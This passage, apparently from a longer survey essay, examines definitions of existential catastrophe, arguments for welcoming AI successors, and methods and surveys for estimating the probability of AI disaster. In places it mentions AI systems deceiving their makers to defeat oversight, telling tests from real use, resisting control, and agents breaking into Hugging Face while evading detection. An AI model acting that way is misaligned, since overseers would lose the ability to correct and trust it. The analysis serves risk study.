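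In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, but he added that in such cases "humankind as a whole is imperiled". IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* treats these as two different definitions, because intelligent life includes more than humans. For example, if humanity died out in a long volcanic winter and chimpanzees survived, some intelligent life would remain.

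In Bostrom's later wording, the potential for "desirable future development" must survive. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes this version alongside Ord's, which refers to the destruction of "humanity's longterm potential". Ord's version is less human-centred than it sounds, because he counts any new moral agents that people give rise to as part of humanity.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) finds two faults with the simplest definition of the term, the extinction of the human species. Humanity will die out eventually, so only a premature end can be a catastrophe. And our descendants evolving into a new species would not in itself be cause for concern. She argues that, from an impartial point of view, replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe either, provided the AI has what makes humans special, which she takes to be high intelligence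 and a high capacity for well-being. Her improved definition is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

The table applies each definition to a case in which machines kill everyone and then build a flourishing civilisation.

| Definition of the catastrophe | Does this case count? |
|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002: end of Earth-originating intelligent life, or drastic loss of its potential | No |
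| Bostrom, 2002: danger to humankind as a whole | Yes |
| Bostrom, 2012: end of Earth-originating intelligent life, or loss of its potential for desirable development | No, if the machines' civilisation is desirable |
| Ord, 2020: loss of humanity's long-term potential | No, if the machines are moral agents and fulfil that potential |
| Greaves, 2023: premature end of intelligent, sentient life from Earth | No, if the machines are sentient |

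A misaligned AI system would itself be intelligent and come from Earth, so in Bostrom's later version, whether the outcome would be a catastrophe depends almost entirely on the word "desirable". To judge that, one would need to know what the machines did afterwards, not just that they had survived.

Greaves rejects the extinction-based definition as too narrow because it leaves out permanent tyrannies. She also considers definitions based on how much of the future's value an event destroys. Suppose that a future run by people would be worth 100 and one without any successors would be worth 0. If AI systems took over and their civilisation was worth 90, the loss would be 10 per cent, which is hardly an existential catastrophe in this sense. If it was worth 5, the loss would be 95 per cent.

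Nobody could know on the day of the takeover how it would turn out, so Greaves also considers definitions based on expected value. Suppose a future run by people would be worth 100, while the AI systems' civilisation has a 30 per cent chance of being worth 90 and a 70 per cent chance of being worth nothing. The AI civilisation's expected value is 27, so the takeover destroys 73 per cent of the value. But people might also ruin their own future. If the expected value of that future were only 40, the takeover would destroy about a third of it. Much of the disagreement about AI successors is about how well the machines would do and how well people would do without them.

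### AI systems as descendants

The economist Robin Hanson is optimistic about future AI systems. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that they will literally be people's descendants. He uses "genes" for whatever shapes the behaviour of people and their descendants, and thinks these have been mostly cultural for at least ten thousand years. Companies are now training AI systems to express human ways of thinking, including humour, friendship, art, law and a love of liberty. Hanson expects those systems to pass these ways of thinking on to the AI systems they help to build.

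Hanson thinks evolution made people wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulgent towards descendants, even very different ones. Treating future AI as a rival would then be a mistake. He compares it to banning people from leaving Earth because those in space might outnumber those on the ground. Nobody lives in space yet, so there are not yet two sides to choose between, and both the settlers and those who stay will be our descendants.

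In a later post, *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he replies to the complaint that this is only a metaphor. He writes that in the general theory of natural selection, a descendant is anything that resembles an earlier thing because the earlier thing caused it to. By this definition, even pebbles set rolling by another pebble are descendants, though not very valuable ones. He considers a descendant more worth indulging if it inherits more from you, needs your support more, does less harm to your other descendants and is more likely to spread.

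One of Hanson's readers objected that stretching the word "descendant" to cover AI systems does not show why anyone should care about them. Many people care about their children because of instinct and upbringing, neither of which leads them to care about software. The objection is right. Natural selection also favours having as many surviving children as possible, but hardly anyone opposes contraception for that reason. Hanson needs a reason to value what AI systems would inherit, and his best one is that friendship, art and liberty are good whoever has them, whether or not we call AI systems descendants.

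His own test also counts against a violent takeover, because AI systems that killed or impoverished people would greatly harm humanity's other descendants. People usually hand over control to their grandchildren as they grow old, and most future generations will arrive after everyone alive today has died. If an intelligence explosion produced AI successors within a decade, those descendants would be competing with people who were still alive.

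Hanson also suspects that the fear of AI is prejudice against outsiders. Carlsmith reconstructs the argument in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*. People who worry about AI fear it more than they fear future humans, because they think AI is more likely to kill everyone or to have values that would make the future worthless. According to the argument, neither belief is true, so the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group.

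Carlsmith identifies the second step as the disputed one. One argument for it is that human values also change a great deal. Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, finds it "extremely compelling" to see worries about AI as part of a wider fear of the future and its changing values. A farmer from 1300 might be appalled by how her descendants live now, and few of them would agree that somebody should have prevented it. But her descendants still need food and company and love their children. Nobody knows how much of this AI systems would keep, so being more worried about AI systems than about descendants isn't prejudice.

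Sutton arrives at a similar welcome by another route, in the interview with Patel. He argues that succession to AI, or to humans enhanced by it, is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

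He then asks people to think positively about this. In his account, the universe went from dust to stars, then to planets, then to life, and life is now producing beings that are designed rather than copied. He feels that people can choose whether to see those beings as their offspring or as strangers. He warns against the entitled belief that humans should always have things their way because they were here first.

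The argument that succession is inevitable skips a step. If the most intelligent beings gain resources, they gain power-to, but people could still keep their own land and laws. Succession requires those beings to gain power at people's expense, which is the step Bales found missing. Even if succession were inevitable, that would not make it good, and Sutton acknowledges that it could turn out well or badly.

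Patel accepts all four steps but does not share the comfort Sutton takes from them. He says that people who expected the next generation to be Nazis would hesitate to hand them power, even though the Nazis were human too. He also compares AI to revolution. A Russian who disliked the tsar in the early 1900s would still have wanted to know what kind of change a revolution would bring before supporting it. Patel proposes treating AI systems as good parents treat their children, who don't plan their children's lives but do make sure that they are honest and refuse to do harm. Sutton doubts that there are universal values to teach, but he adds that change should be voluntary.

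That condition excludes an AI takeover. Sutton and Hanson welcome AI successors that inherit human culture or that people have chosen to create and support. Carlsmith is writing about AI systems that take power without anyone intending it. Those systems could still build a good civilisation, but the arguments for welcoming chosen successors give little reason to expect that.

### Whether anyone would be there to benefit

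A civilisation of machines might achieve a great deal without any of them being conscious. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a society more complex than anything on Earth today in which nobody has experiences or a welfare that matters, and he compares it to a Disneyland with no children. On any view that judges the future by how well its inhabitants live, replacing humanity with such a society would destroy nearly everything of value, however impressive its art or mathematics.

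Competition could lead to a world without conscious experience even if the first AI systems were conscious. If machines without experiences could do the same work more cheaply, the companies or AI systems that built them would outgrow the rest. This is speculative, because nobody knows whether consciousness makes a machine more expensive or comes with certain kinds of intelligence at no extra cost.

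Machines may also come to matter morally as much as people do. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, considers machines with conscious experiences, desires and the ability to make their own decisions, which could give them moral status. Keeping them under permanent control might then be a serious wrong, which gives some support to Hanson's complaint that "aligned" AI would be enslaved AI.

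Some philosophers doubt that consciousness determines whether a being matters morally. In a podcast episode by Qureshi and Wiblin, Andreas Mogensen of Oxford argues that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient. A creature on the sea floor that experiences only faint brightness might have no moral claim on anyone. A machine with real desires might have one even without experiences, because events could go well or badly for it. If he is right, a future without conscious beings, which Bostrom compares to an empty theme park, could still contain beings that matter.

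Greaves adds that successors without sentience need not be a catastrophe if they create many other beings who live well. Conscious machines, on the other hand, could suffer, and filling the galaxy with miserable workers would be worse than leaving it empty.

Nobody can yet reliably tell whether an AI system is conscious. Language models learn from human descriptions of inner life, so they can produce such descriptions whether or not they have an inner life themselves. This uncertainty is a strong argument against replacing people soon, even for someone who would gladly accept conscious successors. Waiting a century to find out would be a short delay for a civilisation that might last billions of years, but replacing people with systems that turned out not to be conscious could leave nobody to correct the mistake.

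### What living people would lose

These arguments all judge a replacement by the future it leads to, but the people being replaced also have lives and rights. A doctor who killed a patient to bring up a happier child would be a murderer, however well the child's life went. By the same reasoning, a flourishing machine civilisation would not excuse killing the people who came before it.

Several ethical views reject the usual reason for calling extinction an existential catastrophe, which is the loss of everyone who would have lived later. Thorstad lists some of them as ways to deny Carlsmith's last premise. Jan Narveson and Johann Frick have argued, in different ways, that adding people with good lives does not make the world better, because nobody is deprived if those people never exist. David Benatar expects future people to suffer. Others hope that wiser and more numerous beings will replace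 humans.

Suppose each of the world's eight billion people has another 40 years to live. Killing them all would take away 320 billion years of life. If humanity could otherwise keep its present size for a million years, extinction would also prevent about 8 quadrillion years of life, some 25,000 times as many. Someone who simply adds up welfare would count these prevented years as nearly the whole loss, but someone who agrees with Narveson would count only the 320 billion, which is still far more than any war or plague in history has taken.

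A thought experiment separates the two losses. In one world, everyone freely decides not to have children, and robots look after the last people as they live out comfortable lives. In the other, AI systems kill everyone tomorrow. Humanity ends in both worlds, but on Narveson's view the first need not wrong anybody, while the second wrongs eight billion people. Even Benatar, who thinks coming into existence is always a harm, accepts that death can harm those who already exist.

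Much the same is true of subjection. A woman who loses her home, her vote or her freedom to AI systems is worse off than she was, whatever one believes about unborn people. It is harder to show that a takeover would harm people born after it, because it would change who meets whom, and they would mostly be different individuals from those who would have been born without it. They could not say that the takeover had made them worse off, since without it they would not exist. But most philosophers who see no loss in failing to create happy people still think it is bad to create miserable ones, and so can condemn a future of permanent subjection.

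Greaves similarly observes that people who doubt that premature extinction is terrible cannot use it as the benchmark for an existential catastrophe, but they are still likely to count a lasting totalitarian takeover as one.

These views sometimes lead to different choices. Someone who adds up welfare might accept a small risk to everyone alive for the sake of a vast and happy machine civilisation, while someone who puts living people first would refuse. They would also disagree about a peaceful decline in which people had fewer children and machines gradually replaced them. But they have little reason to disagree about killing people. If Christiano is right that sparing humanity would take no more than a billionth of an AI system's resources, even someone who cared only about total welfare would see almost no benefit in killing everyone.

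The comfortable society of 2080 is the hardest case because nobody has died and nobody is poor. Someone who cares only about welfare might find nothing to regret, depending on how the AI systems use the rest of the galaxy. Someone who cares about self-government would ask whether people had agreed to the arrangement. If they had agreed in a free and informed vote, their grandchildren would have the strongest complaint, since they never had a vote and could not undo the result.

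## How the overall probability is estimated and disputed

Two people can expect the same future and still disagree about the probability of an existential catastrophe if only one of them counts the comfortable society of 2080 as a catastrophe. Published figures for "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for the probability that AI leads to disaster, also cover different periods and depend on different assumptions.

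CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* contains two estimates from September 2026. Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Max Tegmark of MIT put the chance that people lose control of AI "way above 50%". Tegmark's figure covers the next few decades, assumes a completely unfettered race to build billions of superintelligent robots, and concerns loss of control, which people might survive. The two estimates are therefore compatible.

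### Powerful AI and catastrophe are separate claims

People arguing about p(doom) often conflate the claim that AI will be transformative with the claim that it will lead to an existential catastrophe. There is plenty of evidence that AI could be transformative, such as its test scores, the length of the tasks it can finish and its share of the work in AI research. This evidence doesn't show that the outcome will be bad, since a technology can transform the world without causing a catastrophe, as electricity did.

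Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating exceptional performance on a cognitive task as evidence of a complete path to extinction. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe also needs evidence about what AI systems do when nobody is checking, how quickly people correct failures, and whether they could recover from the ones they miss.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's case for an AI takeover as a set of narrower claims. One is that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can study this now by checking whether a model can tell a test from real work. But nobody can run an experiment on whether humanity would ever regain power after losing it, so the evidence is weaker for the later steps of the argument.

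### Multiplying six premises

In 2021, Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming in each case that the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He gave alignment difficulty only 40 per cent partly because he expected ordinary tests to reveal many problems before anyone used the systems. He gave disempowerment 40 per cent because $1 trillion of damage, about six times what Hurricane Katrina caused, is still very far from the loss of all human power.

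The probabilities for possibility and incentives, which concern only whether people can build powerful AI and have reason to, multiply to 52 per cent. Those for the other four premises multiply to about 10 per cent. Someone who has watched AI since 2021 and is now certain that people will build such systems would therefore raise the total only from 5 to 10 per cent, unless they had also changed their estimates for the other four premises. Rapid progress might lead them to do so, since it leaves less time for safety research, but it doesn't settle those premises by itself.

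Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022 but gave no new figures for the six premises. He had never put much weight on the old ones. His earlier low and high values for each premise gave totals from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his best guess had moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood. He also worried that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already shared his concern.

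Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, chose his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3 per cent, which he later raised to about 4. His result is unusually close to Carlsmith's. According to *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of*, reviewers of Carlsmith's report used the same framework and reached results about six orders of magnitude apart. If the highest had been 50 per cent, the lowest would have been 0.00005 per cent. Multiplying the probabilities of the premises helps people find where they disagree, but it does little to bring their estimates closer.

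### Whether long chains mislead

Someone who gives each of six premises a 90 per cent chance must give all six together about 53 per cent (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). If they split every premise in two and gave each half 90 per cent, the result would fall to 28 per cent, although the argument would be the same. People are rarely comfortable giving a premise 99 per cent, so longer chains of premises tend to produce lower estimates.

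The multiplication is correct, so the bias must come from the numbers people put in. *The multiple stage fallacy* attributes it mainly to people failing to imagine that the earlier stages have really happened. In 2015, the American statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. With a 50 per cent chance at each, Trump's overall chance came to about 2 per cent, but he won the nomination. A candidate who had survived five stages would have been much stronger than Trump looked in 2015, so the chance for the last stage should have been far higher than 50 per cent.

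A shared cause can raise the total in the same way. Suppose that each of six premises has a 50 per cent chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all six are true is 1.6 per cent. But suppose that making AI safe is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that each premise is 90 per cent likely if it is hard and 10 per cent likely if it is easy. Each premise still has a 50 per cent chance on its own, but the chance that all six are true is

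½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27 per cent.

If one premise turns out to be true, the probability of the next should rise from 50 to 82 per cent, because safety is then probably hard.

Carlsmith tried to check for this kind of bias by compressing his argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent. Their product is also about 5 per cent, but he admits that the check is weak because he was already used to thinking in six premises.

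Short arguments can mislead too, because they hide how many things have to happen. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland were. The second group gave higher estimates, even though two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone. Detail can make a scenario such as *AI 2027* seem more probable in the same way.

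Carlsmith's total also covers only one kind of catastrophe, leaving out human takeovers and the gradual collapse that Kasirzadeh describes. Carlsmith calls his total a lower bound even for the kind it covers because, for example, somebody might build power-seeking AI out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives he assumes. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. *Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* mentions Soares's similar complaint that it may be more natural to think of the risk as many separate ways to fail. The reviewer thinks it would be better to ask how people could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and expects that question to produce higher risk estimates.

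*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that long lists of routes to disaster can inflate an estimate, just as long chains can deflate it. If someone lists ten routes and gives each a 5 per cent chance, the total risk depends on how the routes are related. It would be 50 per cent if no two could happen together, about 40 per cent if they were independent, and 5 per cent if all ten happened in exactly the same circumstances. The list is therefore of little use until its author explains how much the routes overlap.

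Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, argues that uncertainty about the premises should move people towards the lower end of their estimates. If six independent premises are each equally likely to deserve a probability of 10 or 90 per cent, the average risk is 1.6 per cent. But in the middle case, where three premises deserve 90 per cent and three 10, the risk is only 0.07 per cent. Most of that average comes from the few cases where nearly every premise is likely. This is a good reason to find out which case is real, but people who have to act before they know should still go by the average. The example assumes that the premises are independent. If they all depend on whether safety is hard, the risk is 53 per cent in half of the cases.

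### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the calculation round and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four "survival stories" and a difficulty with each:

- **Technical plateau.** Nobody manages to build extremely powerful AI because the science is too hard. But progress has been fast, and a great deal of talent and money is going into more.
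- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research. But the whole world would have to agree, and every country would benefit from carrying on.
- **Alignment.** Powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. But they might compete with people for resources or resist attempts to control them.
- **Oversight.** People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. But ever more powerful AI needs ever more reliable safeguards.

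Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count humanity as destroyed if, within the next few thousand years, it goes extinct, its population falls drastically and lastingly, or people lose the ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count it as destroyed if AI systems rule but leave people free in their private lives, so the comfortable society of 2080 would count as survival.

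The next table shows some of their illustrative calculations. Each percentage is the chance that a story comes true if the earlier ones did not.

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
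| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

They conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5 per cent. Even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80 per cent would need to be 75 per cent confident in alignment or oversight to bring the risk down to 5 per cent.

This method shifts the burden of proof to sceptics, who have to explain how humanity will survive instead of just finding fault with stories about its destruction. This is useful, but the result again depends on how many survival stories are listed. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, points out that Cappelen and colleagues partly neglect a future with many superintelligent systems, where well-behaved ones might restrain the others. If the moderate optimist gave this fifth story a 30 per cent chance, the risk would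 fall from 6.3 to 4.4 per cent. Because there may always be another way to survive, Dung treats the method as an upper bound on the risk. He treats chains of premises like Carlsmith's as a lower bound, and suggests combining the two. The bounds hold only if the individual probabilities are right.

In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept in principle that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons he might not, such as illness or a better party. They say it would be odd if something else kept him away. The comparison is too generous to their method, because people have been to many parties and know why guests miss them, but nobody has seen a civilisation encounter superintelligent AI.

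The survival stories also affect one another. An AI system that deceives its makers could defeat both alignment and oversight, so the two may fail together. The success of one safeguard can also make another less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Since there is no disaster, nobody bans more powerful AI, and ten years later a system that can bypass the technology destroys humanity. Estimates of the chance of a ban therefore have to account for how well the other safeguards work.

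### What experts say, and how well they forecast

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts asked other respondents about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The more specific event cannot be more likely than the general one, so the respondents seem to have made the same mistake as Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters. The mean answers were higher, at about 16 and 19 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. Only about 15 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted took part.

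The wording had an even larger effect on timing. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116. A year earlier, the date for tasks had been 2060. These differences suggest that the respondents, although experts in building AI, had no settled view of how it would develop.

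The Forecasting Research Institute compared specialists with "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. From June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts, tried to persuade one another and revised their answers.

| Event by 2100 | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |

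The institute counted a fall in population to below 5,000 as extinction. Someone certain that people would live comfortably without any power could therefore have answered zero to both questions. The figures are not directly comparable with those from AI Impacts, whose question included disempowerment.

In 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. After weeks of discussion, the median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20 per cent among the worried and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. The two groups were much closer on the chance of a bad outcome from AI within a thousand years, at 40 and 30 per cent. The sceptics mostly expected change to come more slowly and wanted strong evidence before they predicted something that had never happened. The worried group thought the danger of creating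 beings more capable than people needed little further evidence.

Neither experts nor superforecasters did well at predicting AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems from two companies reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school pupils. In the 2022 tournament, experts had put the chance of this happening so soon at 8.6 per cent, and superforecasters at 2.3 per cent. The institute later found no clear link between the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts and how much risk they expected from AI. The missed forecasts are therefore a good reason to expect powerful AI sooner than superforecasters did, but they give little support to the experts' figure for extinction.

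Official assessments have been reluctant to choose between such numbers. The first International AI Safety Report (January 2025), prepared with help from experts nominated by some thirty governments, found that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the result could be so severe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research on whether AI could cause extinction and why experts disagree about it.

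### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will be transformative but not that it will end in catastrophe. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares it to electricity, which took decades to change industry because factories had to reorganise around it. They argue that companies adopt new technology cautiously where mistakes are dangerous, which gives society time to adapt. They also think people can control AI without fully aligning it, through familiar methods such as limiting its access and monitoring what it does. They favour policies that help society withstand many kinds of accident over policies that depend on an estimate of p(doom).

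The evidence from 2026 fits their account of slow adoption fairly well, because AI has so far had little effect on overall employment. It fits their view of control less well. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they got past the kind of barrier that ordinary security is supposed to provide, at a company with every reason to maintain it. But people discovered and investigated the attack, as they do with other industrial accidents.

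Their argument is weakest when applied to AI companies. A hospital may need ten years to adopt a new system, but an AI company can use it for research the same day. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay an industrial explosion, but it would delay an intelligence explosion much less.

### The claim that nothing has happened yet

Critics of the focus on existential risk sometimes get extensive media coverage but much less academic attention, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). One critic, El Louadi (2025), argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that by November 2025 nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, or lethal misalignment that people cannot fix, all of which the catastrophic scenarios require.

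El Louadi's evidence is weaker than it looks. He explains that he calculated the line of progress in one chart from the growth in computing power, using a formula that turns smooth growth in computing into smooth progress. The line would therefore show no sign of an explosion even if AI systems had begun to make rapid discoveries of their own.

Another chart shows that yearly gains on a well-known knowledge test fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. Scores on the test cannot exceed 100, and the best systems were already close to 90, so the gains had to shrink.

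El Louadi also thinks that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical. But for nearly all of that time no AI system could do useful research, so even people who believed Good would not have expected an explosion, and its absence is little reason for scepticism.

Part of his claim held up in 2026. Anthropic said in June that AI did not yet design and develop its own successors, and Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the feedback was still too weak to sustain itself. The rest is harder to defend. AI now does much more of the research at leading companies, and CBS News cites the Hugging Face attack as an example of agents acting in ways that appear designed to evade detection. It would also be a poor policy to wait until we observe lethal misalignment that nobody can fix, because by then it would be too late to respond.

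El Louadi's other main argument is that talk of extinction distracts the public from a few companies' growing control over computing and data. The predictions could still be true even if those companies benefit from the distraction. The concentration of power he describes would also make some kinds of disempowerment more likely. A few companies that controlled most of the world's computing power and answered to nobody would be well placed to carry out an AI-enabled coup or gradually reduce everyone else's influence, even without superintelligence.
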